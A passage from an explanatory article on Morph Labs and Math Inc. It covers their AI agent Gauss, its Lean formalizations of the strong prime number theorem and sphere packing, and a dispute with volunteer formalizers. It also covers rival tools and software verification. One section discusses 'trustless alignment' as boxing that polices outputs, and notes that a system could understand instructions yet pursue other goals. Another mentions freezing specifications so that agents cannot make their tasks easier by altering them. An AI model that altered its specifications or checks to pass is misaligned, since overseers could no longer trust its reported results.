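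The result used little new machinery. Rute later listed this among the limits of such systems in a discussion that Poiroux opened in September. Rute expected a project that needed many new definitions, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, to be very different.

The repository names Morph Labs as Trinity's developer, and in June 2025 the result was Morph's work. Math Inc. later placed it first in a list of its own growing formalizations in *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (Math, Inc., 2026).

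### Verified superintelligence

In his 2025 talk, Han also described what Morph hoped to build. He began by saying that machines were developing "not just intelligence, but also sapience and arguably personhood", and asked what it would mean to have more empathy for them. His answer was mostly about computing. He said that a machine is lonely when it thinks far faster than its surroundings respond, and that Infinibranch would give it an environment that could respond quickly enough.

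Near the end, Han turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Citing Wittgenstein, he said that all alignment problems "can be traced to the insufficiencies of our language". Natural language had made language models capable, but he called it a "Faustian bargain". He wanted to replace it with a new, computational language in which an algorithm could guarantee that outputs were correct.

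He called the goal "verified superintelligence", a model that could reason for a very long time, operate other software at high speed, and use formal verification to examine and improve its own reasoning. Its outputs would be checkable by computer.

Morph hired Christian Szegedy as chief scientist to lead its research. Szegedy had co-founded Elon Musk's AI company xAI and co-invented batch normalization, a widely used technique for training neural networks. According to TWIML AI's profile *Christian Szegedy*, he had worked on automated reasoning with neural networks since 2016, when he co-wrote DeepMath, an early demonstration that such networks could help prove theorems on a large scale.

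Han said that very early versions of a model called MAGI-1 had powered the demonstrations, and that it was "coming in Q1 2026". The model does not seem to have appeared under that name. AI Engineer's profile of Morph, last checked in August 2026, describes the company's cloud products and its work with Math Inc. but does not mention MAGI-1.

Math Inc.'s undated vision statement, *A new dawn*, proposes building formal libraries a hundred times the size of mathlib and training AI agents on them. Each checked proof would serve as a reward in training, so the agents could learn from problems whose answers nobody had written down, as Han's OpenAI team had shown on a small scale in 2022. The agents would then write verified software and scientific models, leading to verified AI agents and "ultimately superintelligence aligned by default".

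### What a proof leaves out

Checking a system's outputs does not make the system aligned. Morph had called its approach "trustless alignment" because users could check each output without trusting the model's training or design. The *May-June 2025* newsletter objected that this describes boxing, which means policing what passes between an AI and the world, whereas an aligned system would not need policing. The newsletter expressed uncertainty about how much the distinction mattered in practice. It does matter for Han's claim about language, because a system could understand an instruction perfectly and still pursue a different goal, and a better language would not change that.

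The more basic gap, which also underlies misformalization, is that an output can meet its formal specification without being what people wanted. In Han's server race, for example, a server that returns the wrong pages passes if the test is whether port 8000 accepts a connection. The problem gets harder in areas that *A new dawn* presents as goals, such as protein design and cures for disease, because a specification there has to rely on a model of the biology, and a proof about the model does not show whether the model is right.

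Math, Inc. anticipated this objection. In its statement, the company requires every solution to pass both verification (it follows the formal specification) and validation (it satisfies the informal aims of the task). The distinction is sound, but the statement does not explain how validation would work, which is the difficult part. If an AI system judges whether a result fits an aim expressed in English, the guarantee again depends on natural language, which Han wanted to escape.

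The abc theorem is an example of validation going well. The specification was about a dozen lines long, and Mehta already had definitions to compare it with. Nobody had to read the other 3,500 lines to trust the result, and the amount of reading avoided should grow as proofs get longer. But this depended on a precise mathematical statement and on a person who knew what the statement should be, and no such statement exists for most of what people might ask of a superintelligence.

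Szegedy argued for the approach in September 2025 on the TWIML AI podcast, in an episode titled *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*. He contrasted the informal reasoning of current models, which he described as open to error and subversion, with provably correct formal reasoning, which he presented as a robust path to AI safety.

### A separate company for mathematics

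Math Inc. grew out of this work in the summer of 2025. In June the abc result was still under Morph's name. By 11 September, Poiroux was announcing a much larger formalization on behalf of Math Inc., whose agent Gauss had produced it. AI Engineer does not name Han's co-founders. Hack VC lists Lichtman on the team, and he and Han presented the new result together at Harvard and MIT in September.

Szegedy's position is less clear. TWIML AI still introduced him as Morph's chief scientist in September, but he was evidently close to the new company's work. Math Inc.'s first announcement was about the prime number theorem, which Szegedy had named in a podcast as a target for formalization, as Matthew Ballard pointed out on the Lean forum.

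Morph stayed in business and supplied Math Inc. with computing. The two companies developed "Trinity environments" for Gauss, named after Morph's earlier system. Infinibranch let thousands of agents work at once, each with its own running copy of Lean, and together they used several terabytes of memory.

Math Inc. also received support from DARPA, the US military's research agency, through its Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) program. According to DARPA's *expMath* page, the program aims to develop an AI "co-author" that can propose and prove useful abstractions. Some teams develop AI that breaks problems into lemmas and translates between ordinary and formal mathematics, and others test such systems on professional-level mathematics.

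Han presented Math Inc.'s technology at the kickoff of DARPA's expMath program in Arlington, Virginia, to an audience that included winners of the Fields Medal and the Turing Award. DARPA's page dates the event to March 2025, but this is probably a mistake, since the agency did not issue its call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (DARPA, 2025), until 30 April. The page is therefore poor evidence that Math Inc. existed that spring. Other companies also presented at the kickoff, so Han's appearance does not prove that DARPA was funding Math Inc. The company confirmed DARPA's support in 2026, in the acknowledgements to its sphere-packing announcement, but did not give an amount.

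## Math Inc. under Han, from the prime number theorem to sphere packing

Math Inc.'s main product is Gauss, an AI agent for autoformalization. It starts from a research paper or a blueprint, which is a detailed plan that splits a proof into small lemmas. Gauss writes Lean statements and proofs, runs Lean on them and revises what Lean rejects. If it still cannot prove a statement, it ends with an analysis of the failure. As Poiroux explained on the Lean forum in September 2025, the cause may be a misformalization, too large a step, or a mistake in the written mathematics. By early 2026 Gauss could also search the literature on its own.

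Math Inc. has published little about how Gauss works. Rute noted on the forum that the company might not be training a model and could have built the agent around existing ones. Han and Lichtman did not clarify this in their talk at MIT that month, which one listener found "very light on technical details".

### The strong prime number theorem

Gauss's first public result, announced on 11 September 2025, was the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem says that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x, with a relative error that shrinks to zero as x grows. The strong version limits the size of the error. It uses a function ψ(x), which adds up log p for every power of a prime p that is no larger than x. For some constant c > 0, the difference between ψ(x) and x is at most a constant times

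x · exp(−c√(log x))

Tao and the number theorist Alex Kontorovich had set this as a challenge in January 2024, when they started a community project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. Volunteers had already proved a version with a weaker error bound. Math Inc. adapted the last part of their argument by changing the exponent in a few statements and having Gauss repair the proofs. Gauss generated the rest, including the complex analysis and the facts about the Riemann zeta function. The work took three weeks. According to Math Inc.'s project page, it is about 25,000 lines long, with some 1,100 theorems and definitions.

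People did much of the work. They wrote the blueprint, though a language model supplied some of the informal proofs, and they rewrote it whenever Gauss got stuck. One lemma about an antiderivative ended up depending on a cluster of smaller lemmas. Adam Topaz said that most of the lemmas were steps an ordinary proof would leave implicit. Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense, but said that Gauss had handled larger gaps as the project went on.

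The company's staff also had to catch misformalized lemmas, which Gauss sometimes skipped and sometimes built on. Many were impossible to prove, in which case staff reworded the informal statement. They checked the most important Lean statements by hand. In slides published by the Topos Institute (2026), the head of DARPA's expMath program praised the year's "amazing progress" but noted that people had corrected translations and elaborated the proof by hand.

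Lean users admired the result more than the code. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for "structure" and "class", the keywords that Lean programmers use to package a recurring concept, and found neither. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all of them basic. David Renshaw ran an automatic tool that found one lemma duplicating another and two that followed trivially from mathlib. Such code is hard for others to build on, and Wrenna Robson called its design "bad to the point of being nearly useless". Alfredo Moreira-Rosa thought better instructions would fix this, since coding agents also write flat, repetitive programs unless told otherwise.

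Math Inc. had contrasted its three weeks with the community project's 18 months. Rute thought this could mislead, because many of the volunteers were learning Lean as they went. Avigad, Carneiro and John Harrison had each formalized the prime number theorem before, probably in less time. Math Inc. had also reused some of the volunteers' code, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Gauss would fare against experts starting from the same point. Poiroux said the company had not trained Gauss on the community project. Kontorovich called the result "a great achievement" with "many caveats".

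Rute also worried that the company had "scooped" people who were using the project to learn. He asked Buzzard, who was leading a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, how he would feel if Math Inc. finished it first. "I would be elated!" Buzzard replied. Rute doubted that the approach would extend to that theorem.

### Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24

The sphere packing problem extends the question of the Kepler conjecture, which Hales had settled, to any dimension. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the best packing in eight dimensions centers the balls on the points of the E₈ lattice, where they fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. She and four collaborators soon solved dimension 24, where the best arrangement is the Leech lattice. Viazovska received a Fields Medal in 2022.

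The eight-dimensional proof relies on a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Take a smooth, rapidly decaying function f on d-dimensional space that is not zero everywhere. Suppose that f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at distance 1 or more from the origin, and that its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Then no packing has a density above

f(0)/f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½)

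Viazovska found a "magic" function for which, after rescaling, this bound equals the density of the E₈ packing. She built it from two parts, one that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged and one whose sign it reverses.

Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, met Viazovska there after a talk by Buzzard in November 2023. In early 2024 they began to formalize her proof of the eight-dimensional case, partly so that Hariharan could learn the mathematics. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint. Chris Birkbeck, Seewoo Lee, Gareth Ma and Bhavik Mehta joined them, and they opened the project to the public in June 2025, at the Cambridge meeting where Morph presented Trinity.

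In the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the maintainers say that Lichtman contacted them for Math Inc. in autumn 2025 and showed them that Gauss had filled 30 of the project's "sorry" placeholders. One was a version of a contour integral that had held the team up for months. Math Inc. submitted some of these proofs to the project, then stopped, and the team heard nothing more for over two months.

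At 10 pm on 29 January 2026, Han emailed Hariharan, by then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, to suggest coffee in Pittsburgh the next day. Hariharan invited his supervisor, Avigad. Han began by asking for help with dimension 24. When Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, Han told him that Gauss had finished it.

The team reviewed the code in a private repository before any announcement. They confirmed that Gauss had not changed their definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for metaprogramming tricks, in which code manipulates Lean itself. Renshaw inspected the code by hand and ran it through lean4checker, which rechecks compiled proofs. Because people had written the definitions and the main statement before Gauss worked on them, leaving them unchanged greatly reduced the risk of a misformalization. Gauss also finished dimension 24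 during the review. Once satisfied, the team agreed to a joint announcement with Math Inc.

### The dispute

Avigad gave a more critical account in March in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026). The company had worked openly with the team in November and then "went dark", and he endorsed Ballard's description of the result as "drive-by proving". The team feared that Math Inc. would present the proof as a success for AI alone, which would have been unfair to researchers who were mostly early in their careers. They were more worried that it would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considered the formal proof "close to worthless" on its own. The volunteers wanted to understand the argument better and build a library for later work, and a rushed proof could remove the incentive to do either.

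In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Hariharan said that "it was our project". The team had set part of it aside for a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux said in the same article that Math Inc. was too small to improve Gauss and contribute to the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. The company then tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised to get the whole proof. He said that in the excitement it had not fully considered the consequences, and would be more careful in future.

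The Math, Inc. announcement describes a more deliberate decision, made after the November results, when the company "set [its] sights" on completing the project. Both accounts could be true if the plan formed gradually, but neither explains why nobody told the volunteers that Gauss was attempting the rest of their theorem.

Han, Lichtman and Tarun Chitra discussed the result in *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty*, an essay from the investor Electric Sheep. It acknowledges the seven-person team and the code that Gauss extended, but does not mention the silence or the complaints. Han did tell Hariharan about the result in person before making it public, and the company gave the team time to check the code and a say in the announcement. By March, Avigad described the community as "cautiously optimistic" about the collaboration.

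### What Gauss started from

For dimension 8, Gauss started with the team's blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. It completed the proof in five days, while the team had expected the remaining work to take another six months with existing tools. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) lists what was missing. The largest gap was the proof that the Fourier transform acts as required on the two parts of the magic function. This proof requires moving a path of integration that touches the real line, where the functions involved are not defined. The move is valid because the functions tend to zero along the path as it approaches the line. Gauss also proved a general result about spaces of modular forms that the blueprint mentioned but the theorem did not need.

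Formalizing the dimension 24 proof took two weeks. According to Poiroux, the company gave Gauss only the original paper, and Gauss looked up other literature as needed. It could still build on the definitions and proofs from dimension 8.

Published line counts differ because they refer to different stages:

| Stage | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Dimension 8 before Gauss completed it | about 20,000 |
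| Dimension 8 when Gauss finished | about 80,000 |
| Dimension 8 after compression | about 60,000 |
| Dimension 24 | about 120,000 |
| Whole formalization at its largest | 500,000 |
| Both dimensions as released | about 200,000 |

EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) mistakenly assigns more than 200,000 lines to dimension 24 alone.

Hack VC also wrongly says that Gauss produced both results "with no humans in the loop". People had spent almost two years planning the eight-dimensional proof, and they wrote its definitions and a quarter of the code that existed when Gauss finished. The claim is closer to true of the two-week run on dimension 24, though that run also relied on their work. Hack VC adds that the eight-dimensional case took a team six months by hand, but six months was the estimate for the remaining work.

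The company had tried to address the earlier complaints about code quality by having Gauss shorten and reorganize its own output. This removed more than half of the lines but didn't fix the underlying problems. Hariharan and colleagues, who include Poiroux, report that generating the eight-dimensional proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Gauss repeated similar arguments instead of factoring out a shared lemma. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2 or special cases of results already in mathlib. The volunteers took on the cleanup with Math Inc., partly in weekly online sessions they call "packathons".

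### Open tools and stronger rivals

Around March 2026, Math Inc. released OpenGauss, a free program for running several AI agents on a Lean project. The program sets up the Lean tools and tracks the agents' sessions, while the instructions for drafting, formalizing and proving come from a separate package, lean4-skills, according to Math, Inc.'s *Open Gauss*. Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT, wrote that package and had used AI to contribute to the sphere packing project before joining Math Inc. Within three weeks, OpenGauss had 1,165 stars on GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *OpenGauss by math-inc*.

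Math Inc. also published FormalQualBench, a benchmark of theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, though a company's own benchmark is weaker evidence than an outside one. Axiom Math's prover ranks first on the public leaderboard that Lean maintains for hard formalization problems, with 264 solved. In April, Physics Today (2026) named Axiom, Harmonic, Math Inc. and Google DeepMind as developers of AI tools for verifying proofs.

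Hack VC had invested partly because Gauss could run for days on enormous formalizations, "a capability its peers simply do not have". Gauss lost that advantage before the end of the year. On 4 October, the mathematician Scott Armstrong wrote in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) that formalizing research mathematics had gone from possible to easy in six months. He and his collaborators had formalized several major results in two or three weeks. One was the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the equations of fluid flow, which took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. A 145-page paper of his own took about 36 hours.

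Armstrong used ordinary Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions at $200 a month, plus a server. One agent maps the proof as a graph of statements and assigns the pieces to up to 12 other agents. The key statements are written in Lean first and then frozen, so no agent can make its task easier by changing them. Cheap models write most of the code and get about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest. Armstrong published his instruction files for anyone to use.

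Math Inc.'s work compares even less favorably with Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced after the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean, about 65 times the length of the sphere packing release. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, especially when AI-written code repeats itself, but Rute had thought in 2025 that this theorem was out of reach for Gauss's approach. Buzzard reviewed the proof and found that such formalizations were now "robust enough to be built upon".

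The first attempts by Claude, a general-purpose research model, failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores the graph of theorem statements and lets agents search for results to reuse. The only mathematical guidance they received was an occasional instruction about which topic to tackle next, whereas Gauss had needed a detailed blueprint for dimension 8. By the end of 2026, formalizations on that scale no longer required a specialized company.

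The spread of these tools has made careful checking more important. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena warned in November that AI-written Lean needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on these papers. The Pittsburgh review of Gauss's sphere packing code was an early example of such testing.

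### Software verification and Han's present role

Math Inc. has been moving towards software. Han and Lichtman argue in their essay with Chitra that checking a proof and checking a program are the same skill, because a proof in Lean is a program. They also write that the bottleneck is specification, the precise definition of what a system should do. Hack VC describes a product that would infer the specification from source material, prove that the software meets it, and extend the guarantee to the finished binary. The inferred specification could be wrong, just as a mathematical statement can be misformalized.

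An early example is Math, Inc.'s *Certifying the FRI protocol*, in which Gauss produced all the Lean statements and proofs. FRI uses a small number of samples to check that a large table of data is close to the values of a low-degree polynomial. Many zero-knowledge proof systems, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, depend on FRI. The formalization starts from linear algebra and ends with explicit bounds on the chance that cheating succeeds. It proves the protocol secure, but a program that implements the protocol would need its own proof.

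More companies are also entering this market. In October, Kim (2026) reported in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that &Truth is building on Lean and plans to release its basic libraries for free. A month later, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe* that Sequent, a much smaller rival startup in London, had raised $2.2 million.

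Besides DARPA, Math Inc.'s known backers are Hack VC and Robot, the firm behind the essay with Chitra. Neither firm has disclosed how much it invested. Hack VC mentions Math Inc.'s early government-related work with the verification company Galois and the research organization RAND.

Han is still chief executive, according to an undated Hack VC post that was online by June 2026, and no change has been reported since. Electric Sheep lists Lichtman, Poiroux, Freer, Alex Gu and Dean Cureton as colleagues. Szegedy has probably left. Audible's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* introduces him as a member of Math Inc., but AletheAI, a company applying AI to science, now names him as its co-founder and chief executive.
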